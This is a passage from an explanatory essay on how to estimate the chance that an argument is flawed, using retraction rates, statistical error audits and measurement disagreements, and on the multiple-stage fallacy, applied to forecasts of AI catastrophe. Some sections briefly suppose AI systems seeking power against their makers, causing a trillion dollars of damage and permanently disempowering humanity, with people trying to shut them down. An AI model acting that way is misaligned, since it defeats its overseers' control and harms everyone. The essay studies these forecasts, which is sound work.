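The 2021 rate is about 19 times the raw rate that Ord and colleagues quoted, and it lies just inside the range that Cokol and colleagues had predicted for a fully scrutinized literature. The two figures cover different databases, so the comparison is a weak test of the model, but it suggests that scrutiny affects the rate. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions, and others told The Scientist that the rise may be a good sign, because journals may be more willing to remove faulty work. If so, the rate depends on how closely people check papers as well as on how many papers contain errors.

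Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. Journals retract a flawed paper only if the flaw is serious and other researchers notice it, and many papers have few careful readers. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism and duplicate publication, even though a copied result can be correct, so we should subtract those cases first. Unreported serious flaws probably still outnumber them, given how many errors people find when they check every paper in a sample.

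### Checking the numbers

García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004), in *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, checked whether published P values matched the test statistics printed with them. A P value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. It is calculated from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, so anyone can recalculate it when a paper prints all three numbers.

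García-Berthou and Alcaraz did this for all 181 such results in four volumes of *Nature* from 2001 and for 63 results from 12 randomly chosen papers in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The numbers did not match in 11.6% of the *Nature* results and 11.1% of the *BMJ* ones, even though they did not count mismatches that rounding could explain. At least one error appeared in 12 of the 32 *Nature* papers and 3 of the 12 *BMJ* papers.

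Very few of these errors would have changed a conclusion. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 5%. García-Berthou and Alcaraz could check 27 of the errors against that threshold, and only one, or about 4%, would have moved a result across it. This percentage is uncertain because it rests on a single case, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%.

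Harmless slips are easy to find, even in papers about errors. García-Berthou and Alcaraz report that the median error changed the P value by 38%, and that only 12% of errors changed it by more than 10%. These cannot both be true, since half of the errors must be at least as large as the median. For the second figure, they presumably meant a factor of ten, which would agree with their abstract. *Analyzing retraction trends in urology* gives a total of 679,874 papers, but the figures for its three periods add up to 777,591. The retraction rate is about 0.04% either way.

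Whether an error is harmless depends on how people will use the number. One *Nature* paper printed a P value of 0.014 where the correct value was 0.0014. Both values are significant, so the error doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether there is an effect. The same tenfold error in a risk estimate could decide whether an experiment goes ahead. If the 12% figure does refer to errors of a factor of ten or more, about an eighth of these slips would matter in a risk estimate, rather than one in 27.

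A program called statcheck automates this sort of comparison for psychology papers. Like the manual version, it can find only numbers that contradict one another, so it misses the error when a researcher applies the wrong test but reports the results accurately.

Language models can search for a much wider range of mistakes, including faulty reasoning, but they also flag papers that are sound. To get an error rate from such a search, we have to correct for the false alarms. Let r be the true share of flawed papers, s the share of flawed papers that the model flags, and f the share of sound papers that it flags. The total share flagged is s × r + f × (1 − r), and therefore

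r = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

In an invented example, a model flags 15% of papers. In tests on papers with known errors, it catches 80% of flawed papers but also flags 10% of sound ones. The true share of flawed papers is then (15% − 10%) / (80% − 10%), or about 7%, and more than 60% of the flagged papers are sound. If the false-alarm rate were 14%, the estimate would drop to 1.5%. A raw count of flagged papers is therefore nearly useless as a value for P(¬A) unless someone has carefully measured the false-alarm rate.

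Ord and colleagues used hospital data to estimate how often people make errors in simple arithmetic. Across several studies, errors in drug charts affected between 1.2% and 31% of administrations, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of those were errors in the dose, so staff got the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though such mistakes can kill. Ord and colleagues supposed that risk analysts are more careful and have more time to check, but that their error rate is not many orders of magnitude lower, and settled on one error per thousand simple calculations. That final figure is a guess, and the hospital data may not be a good starting point for it, because dose errors also include mistakes that have nothing to do with arithmetic, such as misreading a chart.

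They also cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. This is far higher than one error per thousand calculations mostly because each spreadsheet contains many formulas. If a spreadsheet has 1,000 formulas and each has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 86%.

A proof checker, such as the program Lean, can remove almost all of this kind of error. Someone writes out the argument in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every step follows logically from the stated assumptions. This makes the calculation almost certain to be correct, but the total chance of a flaw may hardly change. If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the theory and the calculation 0.1% each, perfecting the calculation only reduces the chance of a flaw from 1.2% to 1.1%.

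The program cannot check whether the assumptions are true. It would have accepted a correct calculation of Castle Bravo's yield that assumed lithium-7 would not react. It also cannot check whether the theorem is the one people need. It would confirm that Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, but a reader could still mistake the 5.1% for the whole risk from misaligned AI.

### Measurements that disagree

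Comparing physical measurements can reveal wrong assumptions as well as wrong arithmetic, because different teams measure the same quantity and state how far off they might be. They usually give a standard uncertainty, which describes the typical size of the error. If teams estimate it correctly and errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, two measurements should differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty about 4.6% of the time.

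Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, tested this on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, x₁ ± u₁ and x₂ ± u₂, he calculated how many combined uncertainties separated them:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²).

The table shows how often z exceeded various values. The medical data come from collections of trials of the same treatment. In the laboratory comparisons, several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results.

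| Data | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 | z above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the normal curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | about 10⁻²¹ % |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Laboratory comparisons | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |

Disagreements of more than five times the uncertainty were about 35,000 times as common in medicine as the normal curve predicts, and about 200,000 times as common in the laboratory comparisons. Results for important quantities were not more reliable, since in physics the fundamental constants did worse than ordinary quantities.

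The slow decline from left to right is a problem for anyone who calculates very small probabilities. In the laboratory comparisons, a disagreement of ten uncertainties was only about three times rarer than one of five, whereas on the normal curve it is tens of millions of billions of times rarer. An analyst who assumes that errors follow the normal curve, and finds that a disaster would need an error of ten uncertainties, will report a probability far lower than the record of real measurements supports.

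Some of the large disagreements have known causes. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31, which Bailey considers an obvious mistake. Other causes are harder to foresee. During the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider, nobody realized that current leaking from a nearby electric railway was disturbing its magnets and affecting measurements of a particle's mass. A careful check of the arithmetic would have caught the laboratory's mistake but not the effect of the trains.

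Bailey's figures are for pairs of measurements, and a pair disagrees if either measurement is bad. If bad measurements are rare and independent, the share of measurements that are bad is about half the share of pairs that disagree. For disagreements above five uncertainties, this gives about 1% in medicine and particle physics and 6% in the laboratory comparisons. But comparing pairs misses any error that both measurements share. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, which suggests that common methods or expectations influence the results. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 km/s below the value accepted today.

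Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff studied the history of physical constants in 1986. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes their "surprise index", the share of new results that differ from the old result by more than 2.3 times the old standard deviation. The index should be about 2%, but for physical constants it varied between about 10% and 40%.

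Shlyakhter had proposed a correction for this. He kept the normal curve but allowed the true spread of errors to be larger than the reported spread by an unknown factor t, with

probability density of t = √(2/π) × (1/u) × exp(−(t − 1)² / 2u²), for t above 1.

The number u measures how much overconfidence to expect. If u is zero, the reported spread is right and about 5% of errors exceed two reported standard deviations. The best fit for u is about 1 for physical and environmental measurements, which raises that share to about 25%, and about 3 for projections of population and energy use, which raises it to almost half.

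The energy data include nearly 400 projections of demand in 1990, made between 1983 and 1987. The forecasters gave a low and a high value without saying how likely the truth was to fall between them, so Shlyakhter and his colleagues assumed 68%. If the forecasters had a lower probability in mind, they were less overconfident than that assumption implies. Even so, they were forecasting a quantity with a long record, at most seven years ahead, and an estimate of AI catastrophe by 2070 has neither advantage.

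Overconfidence is not universal. Hammitt and Shlyakhter point out that weather forecasters' probabilities of rain match the frequency of rain quite well. Forecasters make many similar predictions and quickly learn whether they were right, an opportunity that people estimating the risk of human extinction don't have.

Psychology offers a more direct test of published findings, because the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Bailey was able to compare 87 of the originals with their repetitions in the same way as his other data. The two results differed by more than twice their combined uncertainty in 27 cases (31%), and by more than five times in two cases (2.3%). The larger disagreements were about as common as in medicine, and the smaller ones were more common. Bailey found that selective publication could not explain both rates if errors followed the normal curve,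 but could if very large errors were about as common as in his medical data. Some of the repetitions may have been at fault, so the 31% can't be read as the share of original studies that were wrong.

### From error rates to P(¬A)

Suppose an argument has n steps, and each step has the same chance p of containing an error. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one error is

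1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of error per step | 6 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 3% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 26% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Ord and colleagues assumed an error rate of one in 10,000 per step for the 30-step argument about strangelets, which gave a 0.3% chance that the argument contained an error. Their own rate for simple calculations, one in 1,000, would have given 3%.

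The *Nature* data allow a rough test of the formula. The 32 papers had an average of 5.7 checkable results each, and 11.6% of the results were wrong. The formula predicts that about 50% of the papers would contain an error, but only 38% did. For the *BMJ* it predicts 46%, compared with an actual 25% (though that is only three papers). Some of the gap arises because papers vary in how many results they report. Errors may also cluster in the work of careless authors, and the formula will generally give too high an answer when errors tend to occur together.

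What matters for P(¬A) is whether an error ruins the conclusion. If a share q of errors does so, the chance that the argument fails because of such an error is

1 − (1 − p × q)ⁿ.

With 30 steps and one error per thousand steps, the answer is 0.12% if q is 4% (the share of misprinted P values that would have changed a result's significance) and 0.36% if q is 12% (the apparent share of tenfold errors). These figures are perhaps reasonable for errors of calculation in a long technical argument that a few people have checked. They are far below the 11% of statistical results that contain a mistake, and far above the one-in-a-billion probabilities that such arguments sometimes produce.

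All of this assumes that we know which group of past cases to take the rates from. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem, because any argument belongs to many groups and the groups have different error rates. Venturini and colleagues found that computer science papers had about 4.5 times the average retraction rate in 2021, while papers from the United States had about a fifth of it. An American computer scientist's paper belongs to both groups, so its chance of retraction is either about 0.5% or about 0.02%. (Venturini and colleagues warn that the figure for computer science may be too high, because databases cover its conferences unevenly.)

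Rates vary similarly in medicine. The rate in urology is about 0.04%, but *Surveillance of clinical research integrity in medically assisted reproduction* gives 0.47% for fertility research and 0.20% for randomized trials in that field.

Choosing a narrower group of papers makes the past cases more like the one at hand, but leaves fewer of them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* looked at 22 journals with 15 or more retractions each and found retraction rates from 0.02% to 5.62%. A single dishonest author or one editorial error could drastically change a journal's rate. The 5.62% rate might therefore be a poor estimate of the chance of error in that journal's next paper, since it could largely reflect the work of one author who no longer publishes there.

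Narrow groups can still be informative if the difference has a plausible cause. Large disagreements were much rarer when Bailey looked only at six experienced national laboratories measuring physical standards such as length and mass. But the same laboratories did no better than others at chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon, so their skill was evidently specific to one kind of problem. It would be similarly rash to assume that a physicist with an excellent record in particle theory is equally reliable about the safety of a collider, where the argument also involves astronomy.

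For a technical safety argument, a sensible approach is to start by comparing error rates across several groups, then adjust for how many competent people have tried to find a flaw. Retractions suggest a rate of at least about 0.1%, and the measurement data suggest about 1% for large unexpected errors. A figure below one in 10,000 would be hard to justify from any of these data, however solid the argument looks.

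None of the data measure how often a whole theory fails. Journals do not retract papers when the theory behind them is later abandoned, and a paper that applied the caloric theory of heat correctly would pass every check of its statistics and algebra. Comparing two teams' measurements doesn't reveal a mistaken theory if both teams used it to interpret their data. Bailey cites a method for finding the radius of the proton that needs more than 20 theoretical corrections, any of which could be wrong even if the measurement is perfect.

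Counting papers is also the wrong way to study how often theories fail. A failed theory can invalidate thousands of papers at once, so a field's error rate might appear close to zero for decades and then turn out to have been close to 100% all along. A base rate would require a fair sample of theories, including those that people accept now but will later reject, and nobody knows which those are.

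This gap matters most for estimates like Carlsmith's 5%, which would change much only if the chance of a flaw were large. The calculation only multiplies six numbers, so it is easy to check. A P(¬A) as high as 20% or 30% would have to come from doubt about his general picture of how capable AI systems behave, and retractions, misprinted P values and stray measurements provide no evidence about that.

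## Does multiplying many steps give answers that are too low?

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%.

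By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers for the remaining two implied a 25% chance, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, used the case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The fallacy is to list many stages on the way to an event, misjudge the probability of each, and multiply those probabilities into a tiny number. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning and advised others not to use it.

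He blames three faults. People judge the later stages without fully assuming that the earlier ones happened. They forget that there may be other ways to reach a stage, so some of the listed things need not happen. They also prefer middling probabilities, so each stage they add lowers the answer. This gives a sceptic who wants a low answer a reason to add more stages.

The multiplication is correct in all three cases. The first and third errors come from putting wrong numbers into the chain rule, and the second comes from treating the probability that all six stages happen as the probability that Trump wins.

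The first fault explains less of Silver's miss than the story suggests. Keeping his 50% for each of the first four stages and using the market's 74% for the last two together gives 6.25% × 74%, or 4.6%. That is about three times as high as 1.6%, but still a confident prediction that Trump would lose. A forecaster could have defended both the original 2% and the later 74% by giving Trump a 2.7% chance of passing the first four stages (about 41% at each). Yudkowsky concedes that a low starting probability might have been reasonable. The market's 74% also reflected how Trump had passed the first four stages, not only that he had passed them.

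The Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, from a site that analyzes polls, instead attributes the low forecasts to analysts' commitment to the theory that party insiders effectively choose the nominee. That commitment made it hard for them to accept polls that had begun to point strongly to Trump, and it would have produced a low forecast whether or not they split the race into stages. Silver put Trump's chances at "considerably" less than 20% only six months before declaring that Trump would win, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, and later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

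### One hidden fact behind every step

Ignoring dependence between steps can cause a much larger error than it did in the last two stages of Silver's forecast. Suppose that an event requires five steps and that all of them depend on one unknown, such as whether an election candidate is much more popular than he seems. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if he is and a 10% chance if he isn't, and the forecaster thinks both are equally likely.

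Judged alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of these gives 3.1%. To get the right answer, we have to multiply separately for each case and then average:

P(all five) = 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%.

The chain rule gives the same 29.5% if the forecaster uses the correct conditional probabilities. After the first step happens, the hidden fact is 90% likely to be true, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. Each further success makes the fact more likely to be true.

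| Step | Judged alone | Given the earlier steps | Running product, judged alone | Running product, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% | 3.1% | 29.5% |

Almost all the uncertainty is in the first step. Someone who has watched four steps happen should be about 90% sure of the fifth, though they might have put it at 50% at the start.

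Let θ be the chance of each step once the hidden fact is known, and n the number of steps. The right answer is the average of θⁿ, while the naive answer is (the average of θ)ⁿ. The right answer can never be smaller than the naive one, and how much larger it is depends on how strongly the fact affects the steps. With chances of 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%, the right answer is 8.5%, and with 60% and 40% it is 4.4%, not far above the naive 3.1%.

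The rule depends on the hidden fact pushing the probability of every step in the same direction. If the fact makes one step 90% likely and another 10% likely, and its absence reverses those probabilities, the chance that both steps happen is 9%, so the naive product of 25% is too high.

Forecasters who know about this problem can still correct for it too little. In the five-step example, a forecaster who sees that the steps are related might raise the last four probabilities from 50% to 70% each. The product is then 12%, still less than half the right answer. Yudkowsky suspects that people revise their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

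His most scathing example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of whether cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that getting and staying frozen would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, that also made the technology for revival more likely to be developed. Kaufman had listed about 30 things that could go wrong, and nobody can easily work out how such a reason would affect all of them.

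Disagreement makes the revision even harder. Suppose a sceptic estimates the risk from AI because other people consider it high. If the first three steps then happen, contrary to the sceptic's expectations, this is evidence that those people understand the subject better than the sceptic does. The sceptic should give more weight to their view of the fourth step, even without understanding their reasons. This is difficult when the first three steps are only imagined, because the sceptic has to defer to a view that still looks wrong.

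### Optional stages and middling numbers

Silver's last stage illustrates the second fault. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never needed to win one. Suppose that a fight had a 40% chance of happening, and that Trump had a 50% chance of winning it. His chance of getting through the convention was then 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%, or 80%. A forecaster who answers 50% has judged the fight and forgotten that it might not take place. (Yudkowsky did not think this fault mattered much in Silver's case, though 80% is also his guess at what the market thought of Trump's chances at the convention.)

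The third fault is too much doubt about each step, which can make the answer too low even when the steps are independent and there is only one route to the outcome. If ten steps each have a 95% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is 60%. A forecaster who hesitates to sound that sure and writes 85% for each step gets 20%. Small doubts roughly add up along a chain, so doubting each of ten steps slightly too much has about the same effect as doubting one step too much by ten times that amount.

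Yudkowsky thinks this fault is especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence. They have learned that things people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time, so they are reluctant to say 90%. But the market's 74% for Trump implied something like 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention. Anyone who refuses to assign probabilities that high can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps.

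A reader's comment under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests, as a partial remedy, that forecasters should be more willing to give steps in a chain very high probabilities than very low ones. Giving a step a probability of 100% has the same effect as leaving it out, and nobody thinks it arrogant to leave a step out.

Forecasters who choose middling probabilities get a product that is too low when the steps are likely, but too high when the steps are improbable. For example, three steps at 5% each multiply to about one in 8,000, but a forecaster who says 15% for each step gets about one in 300. Part of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is over which case applies.

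### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith's six-premise argument is a useful test because many people have put their own numbers into it. Ten of his outside reviewers gave a probability for each of the first five premises. If we rank the reviewers by the probability they gave each premise, the rankings are positively correlated for eight of the ten pairs of premises. The correlation is highest, at 0.83, for premises 3 and 5. Reviewers who gave a higher probability that safe systems are much harder to build (premise 3) also tended to give a higher probability that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment (premise 5).

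A forum post from 2023 made a similar calculation, found mostly positive correlations, and used them to argue that people underestimate how closely the steps are related. Its author told readers to put almost no trust in the result as a statistical test. The correlations all come from the same few people, so they are not independent. The author also believed that multiplying stages usually gives low answers, but had seen no good evidence for this from past forecasts.

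A reviewer can condition every step correctly and still be gloomier than the others about all of them, so a correlation between reviewers doesn't show that any one of them made a mistake. But the correlation does matter when combining their views. The ten reviewers' average probabilities for the five premises are 57%, 69%, 50%, 61% and 55%, which multiply to 6.6%, while the average of their ten separate products is 10.9%. Someone who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to have the right picture should use the second figure. The first calculation leaves out the correlation because it gives the hopeful reviewers as much weight in the later steps as in the earlier ones, even though the later steps arise only if events have already gone the way the gloomy reviewers expected.

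Two reviewers noticed that their probabilities for the individual steps multiplied to less than their overall estimates. Ben Garfinkel's six numbers multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of percent. He thought the long list of conditions might have biased him downward, and Carlsmith replied that he had the same suspicion. Daniel Kokotajlo's numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall probability. He explained in the comments that his real view was more pessimistic than the product, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

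The forecasting company Good Judgment also collected reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. They first worked alone, then joined a wider group that debated the questions and revised its answers. These are the group's final medians, from May 2023.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
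| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated probability of all six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' stated probability is about five times the product of their median probabilities for the steps. The multiple-stage fallacy may explain this gap, but it could also come entirely from the use of medians. Suppose that three forecasters judge two steps. The first says 20% and 20%, the second 20% and 100%, and the third 100% and 20%. Their products are 4%, 20% and 20%, so the median product is 20%. The median for each step is also 20%, and those two medians multiply to 4%, a fifth of the median product, even though each forecaster multiplied correctly.

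In its survey, Good Judgment told the superforecasters about the worry over weak conditioning and middling numbers, then asked whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from estimating the probability of all six premises at once, and in which direction. This is the right question to ask each forecaster because it avoids the problem with medians.

The superforecasters also answered a separate set of questions that did not depend on the six premises. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level ability, by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. This is higher than 1%, as we would expect from the fallacy, but it is weak evidence for the fallacy because it also covers 130 more years and routes to catastrophe outside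 Carlsmith's premises.

The medians give some evidence against the third fault, because the superforecasters did not drift to the middle. They were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and their low total comes mostly from the 25% and 5% they gave to premises 4 and 5. Calling the method a fallacy does not settle whether those two numbers are right, because that depends on facts about AI and how societies respond to disasters.

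### The case for multiplying

Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each of his cryonics probabilities conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because computers would probably be very cheap in any future that reached that step. He had left out alternative routes on purpose. The main one was reviving the body itself, which he gave less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic.

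He accepted part of the third criticism. In his first version, the categories of "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later reduced. He denied wanting a low answer. Before building the model, he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up to be frozen, and he had hoped his estimate would reach it.

Kaufman also asked whether the pattern was real. Yudkowsky had offered two examples, one of them disputed, and two examples cannot show that a method usually fails. In the discussion of Kaufman's reply, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that identified the first superforecasters, recalled that the project's top forecasters had used the method all the time. Another reader complained that the name makes it easy to confuse Yudkowsky's three mistakes with simply dividing an event into stages. Calling the method a fallacy lets people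 dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it.

Kaufman gives the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict sales, as a case where the method works. Suppose that 10,000 people visit a website, 1,000 of them put something in a basket and 300 of those pay. Multiplying the two rates, 10% and 30%, gives the correct 3%. The business measures the 30% among people who have already filled a basket, so it is a conditional probability even if hidden facts connect the two steps. A forecaster of a unique event has no such group to measure, and has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and estimate the next probability from there. The success of funnels therefore confirms the chain rule, which was not in dispute, but is weak evidence of how well people make such estimates.

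People who refuse to multiply make a different error, the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. A detailed story can feel likely because each part follows naturally from the last, yet five steps with an 80% chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Yudkowsky originally called the multiple-stage fallacy the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because he had seen people use warnings about the conjunction fallacy to justify multiplying many steps into an answer that was too low.

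In both Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's cases, the direct estimate was higher than the product of the steps' probabilities. The product may have been too low, or the direct estimate may have been too high because the story felt coherent. Carlsmith acknowledged the problem of multiple stages in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, but he did not think that giving up on decomposition would solve it.

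### A 2.6% estimate and its critics

In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, replied with his own chain of estimates in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He listed five things that might prevent the catastrophe and estimated the chance that each would do so, assuming the ones before it had failed.

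| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and responded to the objection in advance. He agreed that enough stages and enough false modesty can make almost anything look improbable, but pointed out that people also make mistakes by failing to multiply. He had explicitly estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the others had failed. He thought that even if ordinary training failed, researchers would still have a good chance of solving the problem some other way.

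Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in February 2026 that Adelstein had committed all three faults anyway. His best evidence concerns the second and third steps. The third step assumes that training AI systems with rewards has already failed to make them safe, so such training should not count again as a reason for optimism. Yet Adelstein's reasons for optimism at that step include directing the systems' drives through reinforcement learning, which is training with rewards, and training them in many environments.

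A commenter on Adelstein's essay made the related point that mistakes in the separate estimates are probably correlated. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 25% chance that making AI safe is much harder than Adelstein believes. The second and third safeguards each fail 90% of the time if it is, and 10% of the time if it isn't. Each then has a 30% chance of failing overall, which matches Adelstein's numbers. But the chance that both fail is 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.01, or 21%, instead of 9%. With his other numbers unchanged, the risk rises from 2.6% to 6%. In this example, once ordinary training has failed, researchers have a 30% chance of finding better methods in time, not 70%.

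Harms suggests merging the two steps. Adelstein's numbers imply a 91% chance that at least one of them works, since the chance that both fail is 30% × 30%, or 9%. Merging doesn't change the arithmetic, but 91% sounds bolder than two separate statements of 70%. If Adelstein would prefer 80%, his estimate of the risk more than doubles, to 5.8%.

Harms would go further and keep only two stages: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether it turns out fine if they do. Adelstein's numbers imply a 2.9% risk if someone builds it, so he has to be 97% sure that it would turn out fine. In a footnote, he himself asks why he should be more than 97% confident of a good outcome when so many thoughtful people disagree, and he counts their disagreement as a reason to raise his risk estimate.

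Adelstein had also defended his low total by saying that an outside view, meaning a general judgment that ignores the details of the case, leaves considerable uncertainty about each step. Harms gives an example of where this leads. Someone could say that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving AI in each year of the next century, given that it survived the years before. That sounds optimistic for any one year, but it implies a 63% chance of catastrophe within the century. Multiplying lowers the probability of whatever outcome is at the end of the chain. For Adelstein that outcome is catastrophe, but in Harms's example it is survival, so a little too much doubt about each step makes the estimated risk too high.

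Harms then used stages to challenge the 60% chance that a near miss would save humanity. For that to happen, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, join forces against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms notes, borrowing an illustration from Adelstein, that five such steps at 80% each come to about one in three. Replacing 60% with one in three in Adelstein's chain would raise the risk from 2.6% to 4.4%. But Harms's five steps also depend on one another. A government alarmed enough to fight an AI and win would be far more likely than usual to ban the technology afterward, so one in three may be too low for the same reason that 2.6% may be.

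Harms also mentioned catastrophes that the five steps leave out, such as misuse, for which Adelstein has a separate estimate of about 8%. Adelstein had considered allowing for a safeguard he had not thought of, which would have lowered his figure, but decided against it.

Harms is right that saying "given the earlier steps" doesn't prove that someone has conditioned on them. But the corrections here raise the estimate from 2.6% to about 4% to 6%, which is still far from the book's conclusion. Most of the gap between Adelstein and the book comes from a disagreement about whether present training methods make AI safe, which doesn't depend on multiplying probabilities.

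Adelstein defended his estimate again that month on Doom Debates, whose host, Liron Shapira, suggested that it might be an instance of the fallacy. Shapira has his own list of eleven claims, the "Doom Train", any one of which would let someone reject the prediction of catastrophe. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 blog post, goes through all eleven and still arrives at 42%. A long chain gives a high answer if most of its steps are nearly certain, and eleven steps averaging about 92% multiply to about 42%. The blogger found several of the claims implausible and was willing to give them very low probabilities.

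The final figure of 17.42% is a weighted average of the 42% and a superforecaster median of 0.88%, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters. A year earlier, the same blogger got 37.5% from the eleven claims and then cut it to 3.38% with several general corrections. Applying the new weighting to the old 37.5% would have given 15.5%. So about 12 of the 14 percentage points by which the estimate rose came from changing the corrections, and about two came from changing the steps.

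### Checks on a chain

A forecaster can test for weak conditioning by imagining that the earlier steps have already happened. For Carlsmith's fifth premise, the forecaster would imagine a report from 2060 that AI systems have sought power against their makers' wishes and done a trillion dollars of damage. Before estimating what happens next, the forecaster should write down the most likely explanations for the report, such as incompetent governments or a technical problem that proved harder than expected, and consider what each implies for the next step. If the new estimate is far from the one in the chain, the old one was probably closer to an estimate of that step by itself. It helps to begin with the last step, because it requires assuming the most and people are most likely to have assumed too little there.

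If the same explanation keeps coming up, it belongs in the calculation. Neel Nanda, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, recommended treating warning shots, early accidents that alert people to the danger, as a separate variable. The forecaster can then run the whole chain twice, once with clear warnings and once without, and average the two products, weighted by how likely each world is. Within each world the steps are less closely related, so the forecaster has less to imagine at each step.

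A forecaster can quickly check for middling numbers by multiplying the probabilities of two neighbouring steps and asking whether the result would have seemed reasonable as a single judgment. Steps that are almost certain can be left out. In the later version of his cryonics model, Kaufman removed the steps he thought very likely to succeed.

The forecaster should also estimate the probability of the whole event directly, before multiplying, because the product will influence any later guess. The direct estimate must cover the same event as the chain, with the same deadline and the same routes. If the two figures differ by a factor of five, at least one of them is wrong, and the forecaster can look for the step whose probability would have to change to make them agree. Garfinkel's product was 0.4% and his guess was about 2%. Premise 3, which he had put at 15%, was the only step that could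 account for the difference by itself. It would have had to be 75%, so he could have asked himself whether he believed anything close to that.

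## Why do judged probabilities change when the list of possibilities is redrawn?

Engineers draw a fault tree to work out how a system might fail. They put the failure at the top, its possible causes on branches below, and usually a catch-all branch for everything else. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein drew one for a car that won't start, then removed some branches to see whether people would notice.

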